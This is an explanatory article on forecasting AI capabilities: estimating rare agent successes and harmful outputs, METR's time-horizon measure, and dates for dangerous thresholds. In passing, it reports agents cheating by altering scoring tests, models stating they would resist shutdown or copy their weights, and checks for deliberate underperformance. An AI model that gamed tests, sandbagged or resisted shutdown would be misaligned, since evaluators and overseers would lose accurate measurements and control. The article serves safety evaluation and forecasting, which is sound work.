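Expert best-of-N did much worse, with an average estimate of 3 per cent. Its estimates also correlated little with the true rates, so no simple correction would fix them. The doubling task shows why. The agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on, eight times in all, and succeeds 96 per cent of the time. But even when the expert accepts the model's first proposal, the formula adds one bit, which halves the estimate. Eight such steps give 1/256, or 0.4 per cent, which matches the table.

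No formula can convert the bits of help a task requires into a success rate. A tester can append trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task until it requires as many bits as a hard task, but the two tasks will still have very different success rates.

The formula can also overestimate the agent's chance of success. If only one of 16 proposals makes progress but the model happens to rank it first, the estimate for that step is 1/2, although the agent alone would take it perhaps one time in 16. Such steps were evidently too rare in the experiment to outweigh the formula's underestimates, but they may be common in tasks that agents almost never complete.

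The forum post proposes a replacement, the Expert Completion Ratio. At each step, the expert counts how many of the proposals make progress and continues with the best one. The testers then multiply the resulting fractions. This tracked the true rates better, although it gave 24 per cent for the freon problem, where the true rate was 91 per cent. The method assumes that an agent never recovers from a bad step, which is less and less accurate, and that every good step leads to an equally promising position. The post advises against using any of the indirect methods, including this one, for critical decisions.

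### Many attempts at many tasks

Another approach is to use data from similar tasks. Researchers often measure pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For a single task with success rate p per attempt, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially as k grows. But *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the share of problems solved across a benchmark usually rises much more slowly, along a curve related to a power law.

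*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives such a power-law curve from differences in difficulty between tasks. If success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has parameters α and β, then the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as k to the power −α. With α = 0.5, making a hundred times as many attempts cuts the unsolved share by a factor of ten. The result depends almost entirely on how many tasks have success rates close to zero, and small samples provide the least information about those tasks.

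Testers usually extrapolate by fitting a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the plotted points come from the same samples and so aren't independent, and that a power law may only appear at values of k larger than testers can sample. They instead fit a beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and failures, and sample more from the tasks that look hardest. They compared forecasts with the results of 10,000 attempts per problem, and theirs were at least as accurate as those of earlier methods in every setting they tried.

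This method estimates a success rate above zero even for a task with no successes. If α is 0.5 and β is 4.5, the average success rate is 10 per cent. After 100 failures on one task, the expected rate for that task is 0.5/(0.5 + 4.5 + 100), or about 0.5 per cent. But this estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the task's success rate comes from the same distribution as the others. The beta distribution also implies that the agent would eventually complete every task given enough attempts. An agent that lacks a necessary skill will never succeed, and 100 failures aren't enough to distinguish that case from a success rate of 1 in 100,000.

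Kazdan and colleagues also assume that the success rate stays the same from one attempt to the next. An agent that reads its error messages and changes its approach violates this assumption and would probably succeed sooner than the method predicts.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

AI companies have a related problem when they test for harmful answers, because a model might refuse all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test and still comply with one of the millions it receives after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk by giving each query an elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. Even a query that the model almost always refuses has a small probability that researchers can measure, which is more informative than recording only that the model refused.

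Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of queries. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). According to extreme value theory, which describes the statistics of maxima, the highest scores in a large sample often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

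As a simplified example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

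Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their main test, on Anthropic's Claude models, concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all settings, however, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the true value 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

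They also tested the tendency to seek power, resist shutdown or copy model weights elsewhere, which is closer to dangerous autonomy. The predicted probabilities were close, with an average error of 0.05. But the model was only answering multiple-choice questions about what it would do. Picking the answer "copy the weights" doesn't show that a model can copy them, and agents usually fail at long tasks because they lack the ability rather than the inclination.

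The main danger in this extrapolation is that the small sample may miss a kind of failure. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that the method usually overestimates risk but can underestimate it if the test queries miss a rare type on which the model often fails. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test queries and later ones come from the same distribution, but adversaries have good reason to choose different queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that innocuous changes of wording greatly affect the estimated risk. For one request to the open-weight model Phi-4, the most harmful of 25 paraphrases raised the estimated probability of a harmful output from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

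Angell and colleagues measure the elicitation probabilities better than Jones and colleagues, who mostly used the probability of one specific harmful answer because sampling took too much compute. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, draw samples from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model is to give it relative to the altered one. An answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give counts for a thousandth as much. This method, called importance sampling, provides the correct weights that expert best-of-N lacks. On five small models, it matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

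The method could in principle work for agents, but Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Each agent run's weight is a product over all its turns, so when runs are long, a few of them might have nearly all the total weight and make the estimate unreliable. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers of closed models rarely have.

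A related technique shares a weakness with milestones. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on LessWrong, blends a small model with an unsafe version of itself and extrapolates back to the original. A commenter objects that the two versions might misbehave differently. If the original model's rare insult is "buffoon" and the unsafe version's is "numbskull", increasing the unsafe version's share of the blend makes only "numbskull" more common, and the extrapolation misses the original's insult. The same problem arises if an agent has an unexpected way of breaking into a network.

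### Why a success rate doesn't give a date

A good estimate of a low success rate would help evaluators judge the present model. If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt costs $429, a success costs about $429,000 on average, which many criminal groups and governments could afford. This assumes that failures have no other consequences. A failed attempt on a real network may alert its defenders, in which case the success rate of a single attempt matters more than pass@k.

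None of the formulas includes time. Jones and colleagues extrapolate to more queries with the model held fixed, and the milestone product describes one agent on the day of the test. A low success rate also doesn't imply that a much higher one is far off. If a task is crudely modelled as 32 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 80 to 95 per cent raises the completion rate from about one in 1,260 attempts to about one in five, and a single new AI model might make that difference.

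Repeated sampling may help predict which tasks future models will complete. *Large Language Monkeys* found that models in the same family have similar curves of success against number of attempts, but better models need fewer attempts. If this holds for agents, the tasks that the current model completes once in 1,000 attempts are a fair guide to those a successor will complete routinely. But estimating how far the curve moves with each generation requires measuring several generations.

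Testers could apply the same estimator to each new model and extend the trend, but the estimator's bias might change from model to model. As agents get better at finding their own routes, milestones will cover a smaller share of the ways to succeed, and the estimates may rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Phuong and colleagues got their published dates from human forecasters, not by extending such a trend.

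## Measuring agents by the length of task they complete

METR compares successive generations of models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. If an agent succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its 50 per cent time horizon is two hours. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

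The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent spends working. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A series of small tasks also doesn't count as one long task. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

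### From human times to a horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some ask for a single function or a trained classifier. The shortest take a person seconds. People and agents get the same instructions and submit their solutions the same way, and a program scores the result.

METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. In the original study, they could earn extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. If there are too few usable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking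 the task.

For the agents, METR first chooses and adjusts a scaffold on a small separate set of tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set and checks the runs for cheating and for lack of tokens. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so the formula assumes every doubling of human time divides the odds of success by the same factor. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means its success rate falls more steeply on longer tasks. Setting p to 0.5 makes the left-hand side zero, which gives a 50 per cent horizon of 2^(α/β) minutes.

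As an invented example, suppose that an agent attempts ten tasks of each of four lengths, six times each.

| Human time | Successes in 60 runs | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 54 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 45 | 3 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 15 | 1 to 3 |

The 50 per cent horizon is four hours, and every fourfold increase in length, or two doublings, divides the odds of success by three. That makes β half the natural logarithm of 3, or 0.55, and α 4.34. An 80 per cent success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which the curve reaches at 42 minutes. Real results don't lie exactly on a curve, so METR uses the α and β that fit them best. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that nine variants of one problem count as three tasks.

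At its 50 per cent horizon, an agent may consistently succeed at some tasks and consistently fail at others. When GPT-5's estimated horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across models when they re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. All runs succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if success depended only on how long the task takes humans.

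An agent's horizon is only weak evidence of whether it can carry out a particular attack. The agent may always succeed, or always fail, at an attack that takes an expert exactly as long as its horizon. The horizon is more useful for tracking how general ability changes from one model to the next.

### The trend and its dependence on the suite

In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because some were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also moved to Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations. The table shows how the estimates changed for some models, in minutes, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

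| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

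Each new estimate is within the old interval or very close to it, but the estimates for older models fell and those for recent models rose, which makes progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The change of software explains little of this, since o3's horizon on the new tasks was 116 minutes with METR's old software and 119 with Inspect. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

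The choice of starting date matters even more. The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, which is just under fourfold growth per year, but every 89 days since 2024, which is about seventeenfold. Both figures come from the same January release, and METR gives no confidence interval for the second. The period since 2024 probably reflects current training methods better, but it contains few models, and their horizons are the hardest to measure.

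Rapid growth itself is much less doubtful. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates aren't used to fit the curves, so the statistical model doesn't build the exponential trend into the estimates. METR also found that an exponential trend fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

### Too few long tasks

The fit is most reliable when an agent succeeds at the shorter tasks and fails at the longer ones. By early 2026, the best agents had few tasks left that they failed. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original suite. The additional tasks lowered the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had far surpassed Opus 4.5.

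Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the figure literally. The ends of the interval differ by a factor of 12, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the rate since 2023. Her colleague David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, a model only two months older, but Lee argues that this apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

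Results on a few tasks can also break the assumed pattern that success falls as tasks get longer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* notes that the model completed a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to 16 hours. This is probably because the shorter group included a handful of awkward tasks, not because Opus 4.5 was better at longer work. The fitted curve had to pass somewhere between the two success rates.

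The human times for long tasks are also weak evidence, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29 per cent of the times across the whole suite are estimates. If the estimates for long tasks are all double the true times, an agent whose horizon lies among those tasks will get a horizon about twice as long as it should. Horizons double in only a few months, so the error would be tolerable for a forecast, but it would affect recent models more than older ones and so distort the trend.

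Even the measured times are open to dispute. METR believes they overstate how long an expert would take at work, because the people it hires are new to each project. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new employee or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. But METR averages only the successful attempts, so if half the people give up on a hard task and the quickest finish it, the average understates how long a typical professional would need. Nobody has established which bias is larger, and it probably varies with the task.

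In March 2026, METR corrected an error in the regularization it used to fit the curves. Regularization is a penalty on large coefficients that keeps a fit from following noise. It also flattens the curve, and for an agent that succeeds at most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length, so METR had overestimated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. The horizon of Opus 4.6, for example, fell from 14 and a half hours to about 12. The change is small compared with the confidence interval, but it shows that estimates at the edge of the suite depend on technical choices that hardly matter in the middle.

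When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Better statistics couldn't have solved this problem, because an agent that completes nearly every task in a suite could have a horizon just beyond the longest tasks or one many times longer.

### Cheating

An agent can sometimes get the scoring program to register a success without doing the work, for instance by changing the tests the program runs. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for such behaviour in the runs, and several people review the suspicious ones. METR must then decide how to count runs in which the agent cheated. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it obtained three different horizons depending on that decision.

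The invented agent from the earlier example shows how much the treatment of cheating can change the horizon. If the agent cheated in 15 of its 60 runs on the 16-hour tasks and METR counted these as failures, its horizon would be the original four hours. Leaving the 15 runs out would raise the horizon to 4.9 hours, and counting them as successes would raise it to 9.1 hours, although they are only a sixteenth of all the runs. The effect is so large because these runs are on the longest tasks, where the data constrain the fitted curve least.

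Counting runs in which the agent cheated as failures is right if the question is whether the agent did the task as set. But it may understate ability, because an agent that found a shortcut never showed whether it could have done the work honestly. Leaving these runs out seems to avoid this problem, but agents probably cheat most on tasks they find hard, so the remaining runs are skewed towards tasks they find easier. Counting cheating as success is hard to justify for ordinary engineering work, but in a test of hacking ability, an agent that breaks into the scoring program has shown a relevant skill.

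### Is a task that takes ten times as long equally much harder everywhere?

METR's formula treats the step from three minutes to 30 minutes as equal to the step from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on all 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty mainly from which models solved it, and allowed any relationship between difficulty and human time in which longer tasks don't get easier.

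Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A 20-minute task is little harder for an agent than a three-minute one. If an agent gets slightly better in this range, its true horizon increases sharply, and going from three to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Nguyen and Fithian checked that they weren't fitting noise by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both of their statistical models did better than a version of METR's formula on all 12 measures of accuracy. The improvement came largely from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest agents, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the finding gives no reason to distrust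 recent horizons in particular.

Their method also gives each AI model an ability score that doesn't refer to human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than their own corrected horizons do. METR's straight line averages over the flat stretch, so it seems to have measured general ability on the suite rather than the length of task an agent can do. The growth on METR's chart is therefore real, but the labels in minutes are misleading between two and 30 minutes.

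The flat stretch matters for forecasting because there could be another one above 30 hours, beyond the longest tasks in the suite. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for agents, the horizon could jump from a week to a month within one generation of models. If difficulty rises more steeply, the horizon could stall while ability kept growing at the same pace. Nothing in the present data favours either possibility, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that fitting a straight line to new, longer tasks would hide the problem.

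Human time is also a poorer guide to difficulty outside METR's suite. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.42 between human time and difficulty for AI across 1,676 tasks. METR also found a weak relationship for questions about videos. In other domains, it found that horizons grew exponentially, much as they did in software, but their lengths differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A forecast for network attacks or self-replication would therefore ideally use a horizon measured on tasks of that kind.

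### Reliability and the 50 per cent standard

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticized METR's choice of a 50 per cent success rate, which is far below what most employers would accept. METR replies that a 99 per cent horizon would be very hard to measure, because it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. METR also publishes 80 per cent horizons, which it says follow a trend very similar to the 50 per cent ones.

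The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert between levels of reliability in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then halves with every additional stretch of length h, where h is the 50 per cent horizon:

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the continuous version of the formula pⁿ for a chain of n equally difficult steps. A task twice as long as the horizon has a 25 per cent chance of success, and one three times as long has a 12.5 per cent chance. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon should succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks of about 3.2 hours.

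METR's measurements give much shorter 80 per cent horizons than that.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.28 |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | 0.15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 minutes | 29 seconds | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (before the March correction) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 |

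Only GPT-3.5 comes close to 0.32. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that when Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50 per cent horizon, its 80 per cent horizon was about the same as that of older models.

Differences between tasks can explain part of the gap. Suppose Ord's formula holds for every task, but the success rate halves every hour on half of the tasks and every 16 hours on the other half. The overall 50 per cent horizon is then three hours and the 80 per cent horizon is 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Agents always succeed at some tasks of a given length and always fail at others, so tasks must vary a good deal in this way. Ord's formula could therefore describe how an agent fails on a single kind of task even though it doesn't describe the average over METR's suite.

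METR's method of fitting curves may also be part of the explanation. Failures on very short tasks flatten the curve and lower the 80 per cent horizon, even if they have nothing to do with task length. In the earlier invented example, removing the six failures on 15-minute tasks raises the 80 per cent horizon from 42 to 67 minutes, but the 50 per cent horizon only from 4 to 4.4 hours. In the cheating example, the added successes on 16-hour tasks lengthen the 50 per cent horizon but shorten the 80 per cent horizon from 42 to 36 minutes, which makes no sense as a measure of the agent's ability.

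A fit that gives all models the same β avoids this, because it fixes the ratio of the two horizons. Researchers at METR found that this version predicts withheld results better than the original, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed it on nearly all their measures. Much of the apparent decline in the ratio may therefore be noise. If the decline is real, the 80 per cent horizon is growing somewhat more slowly than the 50 per cent horizon. Between GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every 4.5 months and the 80 per cent horizon about every 5.5 months, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

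The choice of curve matters most far from the 50 per cent point. With a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and Opus 4.5's measured ratio, METR's logistic curve implies a 99 per cent horizon of about seven seconds, whereas Ord's formula implies about four minutes. The success rate on a task eight times as long as the horizon is about 23 per cent under the logistic curve and 0.4 per cent under Ord's formula. An attacker who can make a dozen attempts at such a task would probably succeed if the logistic curve is right and almost certainly fail if Ord's formula is.

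There is little evidence to decide between the two kinds of curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared them on mathematical programming puzzles from a website. Both curves gave almost the same ranking of models and similar horizons. The paper describes METR's curve as a convenient summary, not an account of how a model's reasoning breaks down as problems get harder. That seems right, and it is a reason not to use either curve to estimate small probabilities.

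Whether 50 per cent is too low a standard depends on how much failed attempts matter. They hardly matter in a search for software flaws, so even a 10 per cent success rate may be dangerous. The 80 per cent horizon is more relevant for an agent that has to remain undetected or keep a copy of itself running for months. The 50 per cent horizon is the best choice for tracking progress because it is the easiest to measure precisely, but it does not establish when an agent becomes dangerous.

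### Tasks that a program can't score

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR Graph* (2026) is one of many critiques of the measure since 2025. Much of this criticism concerns whether the tasks represent real work and whether human time means the same thing across tasks. Lee points out that real tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal may change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring selects for clear-cut tasks, and supports this with records of AI use inside companies.

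METR concedes most of this. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, and its original paper found that agents did worse on the messier ones. In a later study, agents scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests did. METR responds that the horizon measures what METR says it measures, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work.

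That is a fair reply to people who misread the chart, but it doesn't help a forecaster much. Many hacking tasks can be scored automatically, since the attacker either gets the data or doesn't, but AI researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking as well as write code. A model could reach a one-month horizon on clean tasks without showing that it can make such decisions.

METR addressed this in November 2026 with a new generation of tasks, TH2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at 3.6 months. The previous suite, Time Horizon 1.1, gave similar figures of 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) since 2024, so the new estimate gives no clear sign that progress has sped up or slowed down. The similarity makes it less likely that the fast growth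 on Time Horizon 1.1 came from its particular set of tasks.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, so measuring longer horizons still involves estimated human times. It also adds more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

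These results support the critics on an important point, because designing a useful evaluation is itself AI research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist long sceptical of claims about rapid AI progress, welcomed the new tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. But two tasks are a small sample of what researchers do. A score of zero also doesn't show how close the models came, and it can change quickly. On AISI's cyber ranges, agents went from never finishing to finishing every time within a few months.

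The gap may persist because developers improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer within seconds. It's much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. Unless developers find a way around this, horizons on checkable tasks will grow faster than the ability to do research, and forecasts of automated research based on those horizons will give dates that are too early.

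## Extending the trend to a threshold

The simplest way to get a date from METR's trend is to assume that it continues. The wait is then d × log₂(L/A), the formula given earlier, where d is the doubling time, A is the horizon of the best current model, and L is the threshold horizon. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours and the threshold is a working month, or about 167 hours. The threshold is 10.4 times the current horizon, or 3.4 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, the rate that Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026, the wait is about 12 months. At seven months per doubling, METR's original estimate, it is about 24 months.

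METR made a projection of this kind when it introduced the measure in March 2025, predicting that AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years if its results carried over to real work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* quotes the prediction and says many readers mistook it for a forecast of when AI could replace most workers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 50 minutes would have to double 7.6 times to reach a month. That would take until August 2029 at seven months per doubling, or until June 2027 at 3.6 months.

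The starting point has since moved. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's November update found recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, a one-month horizon is 2.1 doublings away, which would take 7 months at the fast rate and 14 at the slow one. METR plots its trend against release dates, and Astra came out in September 2026, so the threshold would fall in April or November 2027. These dates are only illustrative, because "about a working week" is a rough figure and AISI has already tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

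Small errors in the starting point have little effect on the forecast date. A 20 per cent error, the size of the correction that METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes, moves the date by about five weeks at the fast rate. A tenfold error in the threshold moves it by 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the fast rate and 23 months at the slow one.

The choice of threshold now affects the forecast more than the exact doubling time, which used to matter more. With 7.6 doublings to go, a doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 moved the forecast date back by more than two years. With 2.1 doublings to go, it moves the date back by seven months.

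### Which horizon counts as dangerous

For some activities, testers can estimate how long a skilled person would need and use that time as the threshold. AISI estimated about 20 hours for The Last Ones, a cyber range. On METR's curve, a model with Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon should finish a task of that length about 40% of the time. But Opus 4.6 never finished the range, and Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so two months later. A two-month error is small for this field, and the uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon could account for all of it. However, this is only one case, and the range had no defenders.

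It is harder to estimate how long self-replication would take a person, because no person does anything quite like it. AI research has no natural length, since an experiment may take a day and a research programme may take a career. Forecasters who want a threshold for these activities have to argue from the kind of work involved, and the thresholds they choose differ widely.

A month is an intuitively appealing threshold because few jobs require much planning beyond that, as Second Thoughts points out. An AI system that could do anything a remote worker does in a month could automate much of the economy. But METR's tasks are a narrow selection of what such a worker does. METR rated the messiness of its longer tasks on a 16-point scale, and they averaged 3.2, with none above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A model with a one-month horizon on METR's tasks might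 therefore have a much shorter horizon on research.

If messiness only divided the horizon by a constant, the formula could allow for it. A model whose horizon on real research is a tenth of its measured horizon would reach any threshold 3.3 doublings later, or about a year at the fast rate. Naam claims that the gap between forecasts and real research tasks is widening, which would be more serious because the doubling time would also be wrong and no constant could correct the forecast. Second Thoughts raised the same possibility in 2025, by analogy with manufacturing, where costs fall with experience much faster for some products than for others.

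The two-month limit in the LessWrong post on OpenAI's red line is only one doubling beyond a month. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, uses a much longer threshold for the automated coder. This is an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he lowered his estimate of the 80 per cent horizon required from three years to one. At the update's doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by six or seven months.

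The required success rate matters even more than the difference between three years and one. Opus 4.6's 80 per cent horizon was about 7 per cent of its 50 per cent horizon, a gap of 3.8 doublings. If newer models have a similar ratio, the forecast date for a "one month" threshold shifts by more than a year depending on whether the threshold requires 50 or 80 per cent success.

METR's assessments of new models also have to look ahead. Before GPT-5's release in August 2025, METR evaluated whether GPT-5 "or near-future models" posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR first had to establish that the measured capabilities weren't misleadingly low. It used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating, but it also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's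 answers to a checklist of assurances gave METR further confidence.

In August 2025, a judgement about near-future models was fairly safe because the best models were so far from the one-month threshold. GPT-5's horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 6.2 doublings short of a month. At that year's pace of one doubling every 135 days, the gap would take more than two years to close. Even if the true danger level were a tenth of a month, it would have been about a year away. With a horizon of 40 hours, the best models have already passed the danger level if the one-month threshold is ten times too high.

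METR said at the time that the approach would need considerable work as models improved. Later that year, METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) listed among its aims better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control, and a better understanding of how benchmark scores relate to real-world ability. A forecaster would need both of these to base L on evidence. The levels proposed so far are informed guesses, ranging from a month at 50 per cent reliability to years at 80 per cent.

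### Will the doubling time stay the same?

METR extends a steady exponential mainly because that curve has fit the data well. It rejects a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. Until growth slows, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This justifies not predicting a particular ceiling, but it gives little reason to expect that there is none. Faster-than-exponential curves have much the same problem, since early data can't show how sharply growth will accelerate.

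One argument for faster growth is that longer tasks may require few new skills. Going from a one-minute task to a one-hour task requires learning to plan, test one's work and recover from mistakes, but someone who can manage a six-month project probably has most of the skills needed for a year-long one. People also have no obvious maximum horizon, and a good scientist may pursue one problem for decades. As an AI system approached this level of general ability, its horizon would grow without limit while its ability improved only modestly. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes is a small example of horizons growing much faster than ability.

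The other argument is that AI systems speed up AI research. Some of this speedup is probably already in the trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, in its review of Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. A forecaster who takes the recent doubling time and adds a boost for AI assistance may count the same help twice, since only further growth in that help should shorten the doubling time again.

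To see what faster growth does to a forecast, suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is then

3.6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

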